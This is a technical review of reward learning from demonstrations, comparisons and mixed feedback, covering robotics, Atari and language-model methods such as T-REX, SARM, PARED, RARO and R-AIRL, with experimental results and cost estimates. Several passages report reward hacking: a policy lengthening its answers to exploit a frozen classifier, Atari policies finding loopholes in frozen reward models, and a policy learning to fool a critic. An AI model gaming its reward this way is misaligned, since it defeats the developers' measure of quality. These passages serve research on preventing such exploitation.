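Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together:

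1. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour takes at least about as long to describe as the behaviour itself.
2. The habit explanation is little more than a description of the behaviour plus a reward of zero, so it is almost as short as possible.
3. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing. A player who wants to lose, but plans as if trying to win, is about as simple as a player who wants to win.
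4. The true explanation has to describe human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. The true explanation is therefore probably longer than the habit explanation.

They prove the second and third steps for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, supported by the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality.

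Inferring a reward from behaviour always requires assumptions that can't come from the behaviour itself, about which rewards are plausible or what counts as nearly rational. The maximum entropy model, for example, assumes that mistakes are random, so it goes wrong when a person keeps making the same one. It would infer that someone who repeatedly tries to quit smoking and relapses simply likes to smoke.

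The Bradley–Terry model, which is used to learn from comparisons, also assumes that mistakes are random. This is more plausible when someone chooses between two visible answers than when a player has to plan ahead in a long game. Comparisons also narrow down the possible rewards more than demonstrations do, and Zeng and colleagues note that only the zero point remains undetermined.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

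Unranked expert examples don't show which parts of the experts' behaviour to improve on. If experts include a worked example in 60% of their responses, it may be because some questions don't need one, or because the experts were lazy and every response should have one. The data fit both explanations, and feature matching and GAIL treat 60% as the target. A developer could instead assume that the experts' less common choices were random mistakes, fit a maximum entropy reward and train a policy to maximise it fully. The policy can outperform the experts if that assumption is correct, but it amplifies their habits if not.

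T-REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, gets the missing information from a person's ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss to fit a reward that gives better demonstrations higher totals, then trains a policy on that reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore lists it with methods that learn from preferences, not with inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot walks 1, 2 and 3 metres in three demonstrations, and the longest walk ranks highest. Imitating all three would give about 2 metres. A reward that rises with distance fits the ranking and gives a 5-metre walk a higher score than any of the demonstrations, so training on it encourages the policy to walk further.

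D-REX, from the same year, generates the ranking automatically. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, makes copies that take random actions increasingly often, and assumes that the more random copies perform worse. If the robot walks 3 metres with no random actions, 2 metres with some and half a metre with many, the reward again rises with distance. Muslimani and Taylor's method of giving random behaviour the lowest reward relies on a similar assumption.

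Both methods extrapolate, so they carry the usual risk of over-optimisation. For example, a robot might also cover more ground by throwing itself forward. In addition, a reward model can learn from random actions only about the qualities they spoil. Random actions make a robot fall over, which helps the model recognise balance, but they may not help it judge which of two steady ways of walking is better.

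### Measuring progress in folding a T-shirt

For long tasks, a developer can also have people mark progress through the task in each demonstration. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses these labels to train a reward model for robots that fold T-shirts. The demonstrations vary in quality, and some operators take much longer than others to flatten the shirt. Earlier methods often measured progress by elapsed time, so the same flat shirt could count as 20% complete in one video and 80% in another.

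Annotators instead mark where each stage begins and ends, such as grabbing, flattening and folding. The team then calculates each stage's average share of the total time and labels every video frame with

progress = (shares of the finished stages) + (share of the current stage) × (fraction of it completed).

Suppose a task has three stages, and on average grabbing takes 10% of the time, flattening 50% and folding 40%. Halfway through flattening, progress is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.35, however long the operator took. One network learns to recognise the stage from the video and the robot's joint positions, and another estimates the progress within that stage.

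Successful demonstrations contain few examples of things going wrong, so SARM also trains on parts of them played backwards to learn what lost progress looks like. The idea comes from ReWiND, an earlier reward model that measures progress by elapsed time. As in D-REX, the bad examples are made from good ones without any extra human judgment. After training on about 630 annotated demonstrations, SARM correctly sorted 35 of 36 new attempts by a real robot into successes, partial successes and failures. ReWiND got 27 right, and SARM without the reversed clips got 30 because it rated failed attempts too highly.

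Chen and colleagues then used the scores to decide which parts of 200 hours of demonstrations to imitate. Parts that made clear progress counted fully, parts that lost progress didn't count, and those in between could count partially. They started from Pi0, an existing robot policy, and gave each trained version 12 attempts at each task:

| Training | Folding a flat shirt | Flattening and folding a crumpled shirt |
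|---|---|---|
| Imitating all 200 hours | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Imitating only demonstrations under two minutes (20 hours) | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Weighted by ReWiND | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

SARM's success rates of 83% and 67% are too far above plain imitation's 8% and 0% to be luck. Its lead over ReWiND is less certain because there were so few attempts. SARM's advantage over ReWiND as a reward model was also smaller on a second task, unloading dishes from a rack, where SARM sorted 30 of 36 attempts correctly and ReWiND sorted 28.

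The weighted policy still learns only from what the operators did, so it imitates their better moments and is not directly rewarded for finding a better way to fold. Reinforcement learning on the progress score could provide that reward, and the team reports that it improved a policy on a simpler pick-and-place task in simulation. The progress score also captures only part of a fold's quality, since it ranks a folded shirt above a crumpled one but does not rank finished folds by neatness.

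## Do rewards learned from demonstrations improve language models?

In three recent sets of experiments, language models trained on a reward learned from expert demonstrations usually did better than models trained only by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same demonstrations. But much of the gain seems to come from other information the methods use, such as another model's quality scores or a check that two final answers match.

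There are good reasons to expect a reward learned from demonstrations to help somewhat. Like behavioural cloning in robotics, SFT trains only on the expert's examples, but in use a language model has to continue text it wrote itself, including its mistakes. A reward can score the model's own answers, so training can correct mistakes that no expert made. Developers can also use the reward to pick the best of several answers.

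### The first attempts

*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) attributes the difference to the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises KL(experts ‖ policy), which is large if the policy rarely gives an answer that experts often give. Training on a classifier's reward can instead minimise KL(policy ‖ experts), which is large if the policy often gives an answer that experts rarely give. Suppose half the experts explain a theorem with a proof and half with an analogy, and a small model writes good analogies but bad proofs. SFT makes the model attempt a proof about half the time. Minimising KL(policy ‖ experts) makes it favour analogies, because its bad proofs are unlike anything the experts wrote.

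A classifier that compares expert answers with a model's answers may simply learn to recognise who wrote them. To reduce this risk, Sun and van der Schaar trained their classifier to distinguish the SFT model's answers from the original model's. They then used its scores to choose among several answers from the SFT model. They left alternating between training the classifier and training the policy to later work.

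Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a second term to the SFT loss for each token:

loss = −log π(a|s) + λ(V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′))².

Here s is the text so far, a is the next token, s′ is the text with that token added, and V is a learned estimate of future reward. The expression in brackets is proportional to the reward that the model implicitly gives the token. The extra term keeps these rewards small, which ties each token's probability to the text that follows it. With λ = 0, only the SFT loss remains.

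In models of up to 3 billion parameters, this method slightly improved performance in mathematics, summarisation and translation, and made answers more varied. SFT overfitted on the smallest subsets of one summarisation dataset, but the new method did not. A version that also trained on the model's own outputs learned rewards that had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of summary quality, but only 0.17 with whether a mathematical answer was correct.

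Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that SFT is a special case of this kind of inverse reinforcement learning, so an SFT model contains a reward for every token. Reinforcement learning with that reward outperformed SFT on instruction-following tests.

### Eight features and a simple classifier

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learn a reward that is simple enough for a developer to inspect. Their method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers:

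- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, both from a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters
- the shares of five topics, which a statistical model finds from the words used
- the answer's length.

A logistic classifier then estimates the probability that an expert wrote the answer. Its inputs are the eight numbers, their squares and the product of each pair, so it has 44 weights plus a constant. The reward is the logarithm of that probability. As in GAIL, the method refits the classifier as the policy changes.

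The expert demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 rather than people. It answered each of 2,000 prompts from HH-RLHF once for an adult and once, under stricter instructions, for a child. The team fitted a classifier for each audience and trained a single 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 policy to serve both. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's, excluding ties. For DPO, each pair consisted of an expert answer and an answer from the Qwen model that was labelled as worse.

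| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| PARED without SFT | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | – | 82.0% |
| SFT, then Gemma's two scores as the reward | – | 73.8% |
| SFT, then PARED | 65.5% | 85.8% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED improved on SFT by 6.8 points. Its lead over DPO is less certain, because the confidence intervals overlap and don't account for differences between training runs.

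With 500 demonstrations, adding PARED to SFT raised the win rate by 7.6 points, but PARED without SFT did nearly as well as the two combined. SFT alone brought no improvement for adults, with a win rate of 46.9%. The benefit of adding PARED to SFT on so little data may not be robust. In a separate test without the length feature, SFT alone and SFT followed by PARED both reached 58.0%, while PARED without SFT reached 70.7%. Both PARED figures may be too high, because the team used the same judgments to choose which versions of the policy to report and to calculate their win rates.

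### How much the demonstrations contributed

Two of PARED's features are quality scores from Gemma, so some of its gain may come from those scores and not from the demonstrations. The original Qwen model, trained to maximise the average of the two scores without any expert answers, reached 72.4%, about the same as PARED without SFT. It also beat both PARED results with 500 demonstrations, although it had more prompts to train on.

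After SFT, the demonstrations seem to have mattered more. Training with Gemma's scores alone then lowered the win rate from 79.0% to 73.8%, while PARED raised it, perhaps because the demonstrations showed how to weigh the features. But Gemma's scores alone did better than PARED when the policy was a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. That policy's win rate against the original model was 50.1% after SFT. PARED raised it to 61.8%, while Gemma's scores alone raised it to 75.9%.

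PARED did well on another set of prompts, for which DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the demonstrations. A Qwen policy reached 56.1% with SFT, 66.6% with SFT followed by PARED, and 71.7% with PARED alone.

The gain in the stage after SFT doesn't seem to come from closer imitation. At the start of that stage, the classifier could barely distinguish the Qwen policy's answers from GPT-5.1's. By the end, the policy's answers were further from the demonstrations on the eight features combined, but the judge rated them higher.

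### Recognising an expert is easier than choosing an answer

Wiliński and colleagues also used the classifier to pick the best of 16 answers from another model, GPT-OSS-20B. The classifier distinguished that model's answers from the demonstrations well, with an AUC of 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. AUC is the chance that a random expert answer scores higher than a random model answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Yet the judge preferred the classifier's choice to another of the 16 answers only 58.2% of the time. For adults the figure was 54.1%, which is not clearly better than chance.

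The high AUC measures differences between two models' answers, while best-of-16 depends on differences among one model's answers to the same prompt. Suppose GPT-5.1 wrote long answers 90% of the time and the other model 10% of the time. Length alone would give an AUC of 0.90, but it wouldn't help choose among one model's answers if the long ones were no better.

A control experiment suggests that authorship mattered. The AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.68 when GPT-5.1 wrote both the demonstrations and the ordinary answers. The 16 answers to each prompt were also very similar, so choosing the best one could help less.

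### How the policy exploited length

PARED's visible weights helped the team find a flaw in the reward. In one test, they fitted the classifier once and then froze it. The frozen classifier gave length a positive weight for both audiences, and a policy that started from SFT learned to exploit this by lengthening its answers from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By then the classifier rated the policy's answers as more expert than GPT-5.1's about 92% of the time, but the policy's win rate was 58.1%, compared with 79.0% for SFT alone.

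Refitting the classifier prevented this because, as in GAIL, the reward starts to penalize a feature once the policy shows more of it than the experts do. With refitting, answers averaged 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%.

Removing length from the features worked almost as well. The win rate after SFT was 83.7% with a frozen classifier and 84.6% with a refitted one. Without the length feature, PARED also reached 84.6% when it started from the original model, so SFT added no benefit. However, a developer must first work out which feature the policy will exploit.

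### A critic that sees both answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) replaces the small classifier with a language model that reasons before it judges. Its method, RARO, trains one model in two roles. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it compares that answer with the expert's and either guesses which is the expert's or declares a tie.

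On the mathematical tasks, the critic earns 1 point for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and nothing for a mistake, so it should declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure. The policy earns 1 point if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie, so it still earns a steady reward when its answers are as good as the expert's. Half of the critic's pairs come from earlier in training, which stops the policy from returning to old ways of fooling the critic that the critic can no longer detect.

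The team tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the policy must write an expression that makes 24 from four given numbers, and GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations. DeepMath is a varied set of about 103,000 mathematics problems with known answers. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website. GPT-5 wrote a prompt to match each poem and later judged the policy's poems against the originals.

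The table gives Qwen 2.5 models' accuracy on the first two tasks and their win rate against the original poems on the third. "Likelihood reward" means reinforcement learning that rewards reasoning for making the expert's answer more probable. The verifier is a program that checks the final answer.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 29.6% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
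| SFT | 40.7% | 35.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| SFT with reasoning added by the model | 12.5% | 34.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Up to three rounds of DPO | 40.4% | 33.0% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2% | 37.7% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 50.9% | 66.2% | – |

RARO beat every method that had no verifier, but training with a verifier worked better. SFT was at a disadvantage because the demonstrations contained answers without reasoning. SFT's accuracy on Countdown stayed at 40.7% regardless of the token limit. RARO's rose from 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096, so its advantage came from learning to reason at length.

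Poetry is the most relevant task because no program can check whether a poem is good. RARO's win rate on poetry was more than four times SFT's, although both rates depend on GPT-5's judgments.

RARO's critic was also good at choosing answers. On DeepMath, using it to judge a knockout tournament among 16 answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. Choosing among 16 answers with PARED's classifier helped much less, probably because the classifier had learned to distinguish two authors. RARO's critic had to learn what makes an answer correct, and correctness also varies among one model's answers.

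### Rewards for steps of reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Their critic is a separate model that scores a solution token by token. Training it only to tell experts' solutions from the policy's would mostly teach it to recognise style. Their method, R-AIRL, therefore sorts the examples as follows:

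- Good examples are the experts' solutions and any policy solutions with the same final answer as the expert's.
- Bad examples are policy solutions with a different final answer, and expert solutions with errors inserted.

Both groups contain text from experts and from the policy, so style is a less reliable clue. The critic can score a solution once at the end, every 15 tokens, or at every token.

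The team tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), medical examination questions (MedReason) and broad academic questions (MMLU-Pro), using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Training with the best version of the reward beat SFT in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Its lead was 14 to 16 points on GSM8K and about 2 points in the other four wins. With the Llama model, SFT was better by 3.9 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.9 on MedReason. The comparison doesn't include the models before training, so the large gains on GSM8K may be partly due to SFT making the models worse by training them to copy the human solutions.

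Scoring only the end of a solution usually worked best. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 85.8% accuracy on GSM8K with that reward, compared with 78.8% with a score every 15 tokens and 38.4% with a score at every token.

The same critics improved best-of-16 sampling in 26 of 27 cases. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the policy that had reached only 38.4%. The policy at 85.8% gained 3.0 points.

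Scores at every token can also show where a solution goes wrong. The team inserted one arithmetic error into each correct solution in a set and checked where the reward fell most sharply. With the Llama critic, this was within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. But the critic had trained on the same kinds of inserted error, so it may be worse at finding mistakes that models make on their own.

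Most of the benefit for training depends on matching final answers. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 31% accuracy on GSM8K when its critic learned only to separate expert solutions from the policy's. Counting policy solutions with matching answers as good raised accuracy to 56%, and inserting errors added at most 2 more points. A developer who can check final answers with a program could reward matches directly, which is much the same as training with a verifier. Training with a verifier beat R-AIRL in all nine combinations.

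### What the rewards can detect

PARED can respond only to the features that a developer chooses, so it would detect a false statement in a well-written answer only if the statement lowered Gemma's scores. RARO's critic evaluates the whole answer and can respond to anything the model is able to detect, but Cai and colleagues say it is hard to extract a stable set of criteria from its judgments. R-AIRL's critic can respond to a single wrong step, although it learned to do so from questions with clear final answers.

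In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to fix faulty programs, using a reward from a classifier that learned from human programmers' demonstrations. On its own, this reward taught the policy to make small changes, as people do, but didn't make its fixes correct more often. When the policy earned the reward only for code that passed its tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the changes stayed small. The size of a change is easy to see in an example, but judging whether the change is correct requires understanding the program.

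### Stability and cost

Training a reward and a policy together has long been unstable for language models. Wulfmeier and colleagues got GAIL to work on one model family only by starting from SFT, and found it very hard to stabilise on another. Newer methods are more stable, though not in every setting. Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability when they refitted PARED's small classifier. RARO trained steadily on mathematics, but its rewards fluctuated on poetry even as the poems generally improved. R-AIRL was fairly stable with one score per solution, but with a score at every token, the reward sometimes rose while accuracy did not.

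This makes it important to know when to stop training. Fanconi and colleagues kept the version of each model with the most correct answers on a validation set, and Cai and colleagues also chose versions by validation performance. A developer with no way to check answers would need people or another model to judge the versions. PARED's results come from the end of training rather than from a chosen version, except in the test with 500 demonstrations and no length feature.

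All three methods take more computation than SFT because the policy must generate new answers throughout training. PARED's classifier takes almost no computation, but a model with 27 billion parameters must score every answer. R-AIRL trains a critic as large as the policy and updates it three times for each policy update. RARO uses one model as both policy and critic, but each training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step with a verifier, and on Countdown it also needed more steps. Cai and colleagues used 16 to 32 H100 GPUs for RARO and 8 for SFT.

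### When SFT is the better choice

SFT alone is the better choice when demonstrations show everything the model should do and developers can't easily check whether the model is exploiting a learned reward. With 4,000 demonstrations, SFT alone beat the standard version of PARED without SFT by 7 points. It also suits tasks that call for short answers, since on Countdown it was 7.6 points more accurate than RARO when both were limited to 256 tokens.

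The case for SFT is weaker when the demonstrations leave out the expert's reasoning, as in DeepMath, where SFT slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy. It may also be weaker with only a few hundred demonstrations, but the evidence for this comes from PARED, where other models produced both the demonstrations and the quality scores. RARO's smallest dataset had about 40,000 demonstrations, so its results don't show whether a critic could learn from a few hundred answers by human experts.

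## Do different kinds of feedback work better together?

Combining kinds of feedback helps when one supplies information that another lacks. In some Atari games, for example, a policy learned nothing from comparisons until it had demonstrations to start from. But a weak source can make the combined reward worse, especially if the method overestimates how reliable that source is. Most of the evidence comes from simulated feedback.

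### Treating all feedback as a choice

To combine a demonstration with a comparison, a method has to treat both as evidence about the same reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, do this by describing any feedback as a choice from a set of options. They assume that

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / (sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options).

Here β measures how reliably the person picks better options, and has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best option. What differs between kinds of feedback is the set of options:

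- In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. The formula then becomes the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in reward multiplied by β.
- In a demonstration, the options are all the behaviours the person could have shown.
- In a correction, such as pushing a moving robot arm aside, the options are all the pushes the person could have given. The method works out how each push would have changed the rest of the movement, and scores the resulting movements.

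Nobody lists the options a person chose from when giving a demonstration or correction, so the method has to guess them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats corrections more simply, as a preference for the corrected movement over the original. Switching a robot off also fits the formula, as a choice between stopping the robot and letting it continue.

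If the person's errors are independent, the probabilities of separate pieces of feedback multiply. Suppose a robot can take three routes across a room, and there are two candidate rewards:

| Route | Reward if the rug doesn't matter | Reward if the rug matters |
|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 2 | 0 |
| Around the rug | 1 | 2 |
| Long detour | 0 | 1 |

The person demonstrates the route around the rug. With β = 1, the chance of this is 24% if the rug doesn't matter and 67% if it does. The person also says that going around is better than going across, which has a chance of 27% if the rug doesn't matter and 88% if it does. Multiplying the two chances gives 0.066 if the rug doesn't matter and 0.586 if it does. If the two rewards were equally likely at first, the probability that the rug matters is now 0.586/(0.066 + 0.586), or 90%. The demonstration alone would have given 73% and the comparison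 alone 77%.

### Overestimating the demonstrator

Now suppose the rug matters, but the person is steering with an awkward joystick and crosses it by accident. The comparison is still correct, and its β is still 1. The conclusion then depends on the β assumed for the demonstration:

| Assumed β for the demonstration | Probability that the rug matters |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 77% |
| 0.3 | 64% |
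| 1 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.8% |

At β = 3, it would take six such comparisons to outweigh one slip of the joystick. Assuming too low a β does much less harm. If the demonstration had been correct, lowering its β from 1 to 0.3 would have reduced the final probability only from 90% to 82%.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove that this asymmetry is general in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. If a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, but if they make none, the true reward remains among the best fits at any β. The paper therefore recommends guessing a low β or, better, measuring β separately for each kind of feedback by asking the person to pursue a reward the developer already knows. In simulated grid worlds, 20 pieces of this calibration feedback worked about as well as knowing the true β.

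During calibration, the developer knows what the person is trying to do, so calibration provides information that Armstrong and Mindermann showed behaviour alone can't. It still assumes that the person will make similar mistakes in the real task.

The value of β also affects which kind of feedback to ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, where the feedback contained no mistakes, demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are unreliable, even if they are equally unreliable at both. The common practice of starting with demonstrations is therefore not always best.

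### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested demonstrations and preferences together on nine games. A game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game, and the policy first learned to imitate them. A labeller then repeatedly chose the better of two clips of the policy's play, each under two seconds long. The policy trained on a reward model fitted to these choices while continuing to learn from the demonstrations. In most runs, the labels came from the game's score rather than from a person.

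Adding comparisons to imitation improved performance in at least seven of the nine games, and adding demonstrations to comparisons helped greatly in four. In two of these four, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the policy made no progress with comparisons alone, because early in training it rarely reaches anything worth rewarding and most pairs of clips look equally bad. In Q\*bert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 alone. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

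In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference. In the racing game Enduro they lowered performance, because the tester played poorly and the policy learned to imitate that play. Gradually phasing out the imitation fixed this, but lowered scores in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the policy still needed the demonstrations.

Comparisons could also do harm. In Private Eye, they made the policy much worse than imitation alone, unless the team also trained the reward model on the demonstrations by pairing clips from them with clips of the policy's early play and automatically labelling the demonstration as better. The same method lowered scores in Breakout, where the demonstrations were poor.

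Using both kinds of feedback did not prevent over-optimisation. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new policies on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the policies found loopholes that sharply raised their predicted reward while their real scores collapsed. The team saw no lasting exploitation when labelling continued during training, because labellers could mark the new behaviour as bad.

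### Fitting one reward to both

Chatbot developers usually use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and train the reward model only on comparisons. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) warns that training on the two in sequence can lose information that only the demonstrations contain.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, instead fit one reward to both. Their method, AIHF, maximises

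α × (log-probability of the demonstrations) + (log-probability of the comparisons),

where α sets the weight of the demonstrations. The first term uses the policy that is optimal for the current reward, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the reward, which raises the scores of demonstrations relative to the policy's own answers, and of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

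They illustrate the difference with two equally good answers. Suppose 100 demonstrations split evenly between them, but 6 of 10 comparisons happen to favour the first. The standard sequence starts from a policy that gives each answer half the time, then applies a reward based only on the comparisons. With a KL weight of 1, the resulting policy gives the first answer 60% of the time. AIHF pools the demonstrations and comparisons, so it gives the first answer 56/110, or 51%, of the time. If both sources favoured the first answer by 60% to 40%, the standard sequence would multiply the odds and reach 69%, while AIHF would stay at 60%.

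This pooling helps if the two sources are about equally reliable. If the demonstrators were careless, giving each demonstration the same weight as a comparison would repeat the mistake from the rug example.

AIHF's advantage was clearest when comparisons were scarce or poor. In one test, a small language model learned to write positive film reviews from 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 to 3,000 comparisons. Fewer comparisons significantly lowered the quality of the final policy with the standard sequence, but only slowed training with AIHF. AIHF also did much better on three simulated robot tasks, and somewhat better at training models of 160 million and 1 billion parameters to give helpful answers.

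These tests favoured a method that relies on demonstrations. In the film-review and robot tasks, the demonstrations were much better than even the preferred behaviour in the comparisons. In the helpfulness test, Li and colleagues used the same reward model to select the demonstrations and to judge the results. They did not test a reward learned from the demonstrations alone, so it is unclear how much the comparisons contributed.

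### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared more kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks. Six involve walking, running or swimming, three involve driving, and in one a robot arm sweeps an object into place. The team recorded behaviour from policies at different stages of training, cut it into segments of up to 50 steps, and used the true reward and expert policies to simulate feedback:

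| Feedback | How the team simulated it |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on the segment's total reward |
| Comparison | The segment with the higher total reward wins, and near-ties are left out |
| Demonstration | An expert policy's behaviour, treated as better than random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's better attempt from the same starting point, treated as better than the original |
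| Description | The average reward of a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive comparison | The group with the higher average reward wins |

Each reward model was trained on about 10,000 pieces of one kind of feedback, and a policy was then trained on that reward. Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally gave the best policies, although demonstrations were best for Swimmer, a snake-like swimming robot. On three tasks, at least one kind of feedback produced a policy as good as the experts. On others, such as Swimmer and the four-legged Ant, policies did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

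Descriptions may not work as well when people give them. A simulated description gives the exact average reward for a specific kind of moment, so 10,000 of them nearly reveal the true reward. To give the same feedback, a person would have to put a number on thousands of combinations of joint positions and movements.

Comparisons still worked relatively well with less feedback, while ratings and descriptions became noticeably worse. This suggests that comparisons are a good choice when feedback is limited. However, descriptions might have worked better if the team had formed fewer, broader groups instead of creating groups from the full dataset and then dropping some.

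Metz and colleagues also added noise to the feedback. Descriptions were the most robust, and noise seriously harmed them only on Swimmer. Rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward. A moderate amount of noise sometimes improved the final policy, especially with corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from learning too much from nearly identical pairs. Agreement with the true reward was a poor predictor of policy performance. On Humanoid, a walking task, rewards learned from demonstrations agreed poorly with the true reward but produced nearly expert policies. On Ant, agreement was high but the policies were weak.

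### Did combining all six help?

The team combined the six kinds of feedback by averaging the predictions of the six reward models. A second version gave less weight to models whose predictions were uncertain. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the combination matched the best single kind. On Walker2d, a walking task, it was no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. The HalfCheetah result is less impressive because the combined reward used six times as much feedback as each single kind.

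Choosing which kinds of feedback to combine worked better. In an earlier experiment on HalfCheetah with five kinds of feedback, every pair without corrections did better than either kind alone. Corrections were the weakest kind, and including them made the results worse. A simple average gives a bad reward model as much influence as a good one.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) avoid averaging in *MAVRL* by fitting a single reward to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, with a separate probability formula for each. The formula for ratings has learned boundaries between scores, so the step from 3 to 4 can be larger than the step from 7 to 8. In the formula for stops, the chance that a person intervenes grows as mistakes accumulate. Baur and colleagues report that the joint reward did better than rewards learned from one kind of feedback and that the resulting policies coped better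 with changes to the environment, although this feedback was simulated too.

### What changes with real people

Ibarz and colleagues repeated part of their Atari experiment with contractors as labellers. Human labels did about as well as simulated ones in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which mattered mainly in Montezuma's Revenge. Their preferences also differed from the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which did not lower the score, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. All of these runs included demonstrations, so they don't show how much demonstrations help when people do the labelling.

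In a user study by Ghosal and colleagues, measuring β from people's own feedback led to more accurate rewards than assuming a default value, even though real people make systematic mistakes that the formula doesn't describe.

Human mistakes may make combined feedback less useful than simulations suggest, because multiplying probabilities assumes that errors in one kind of feedback are unrelated to errors in another. Someone who misunderstands the task will probably give both a misleading demonstration and misleading comparisons, and the formula would count them as independent evidence for the same wrong reward.

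## What does a fixed budget buy?

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, spent the same amount of money on human comparisons as on comparisons generated and labelled by language models, and trained policies on each. With budgets of up to $1,000, the policies trained on synthetic comparisons were at least as good as those trained on human ones, and usually much better. At $13,000, human comparisons caught up on one of two tasks, and only for two of three base models. The study did not train reward models, so the results are less informative about them.

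### What a label costs

A human comparison costs an estimated $1.30, based on a 2022 Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. A synthetic comparison cost about $0.01 for the helpfulness task and $0.02 for summarisation, which covers writing a prompt and two answers and choosing between them. For helpfulness, $1,000 therefore buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

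Labelling accounts for nearly all the cost of the synthetic data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the helpfulness conversations for $16, but labelling them cost $1,053 because a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge voted 32 times on each pair. A single vote matched the majority 92% of the time on average, so using one vote per pair would have cut the total cost by about 95% but made the labels noisier.

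The price of human comparisons varies much more. Liu and colleagues estimate that their annotators' comparisons cost $0.10 to $0.70 each and took between 10 seconds and five minutes. If a specialist earns $100 an hour and needs five minutes per comparison, each one would cost more than $8.

### The same money spent on people or models

For each budget, Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on the preferred answers and then trained it on the pairs with DPO. The base models were Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Budgets ranged from $100 to $1,000, and human data also had a $13,000 budget. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared each trained model's answers with the preferred answers in a public test set of human comparisons.

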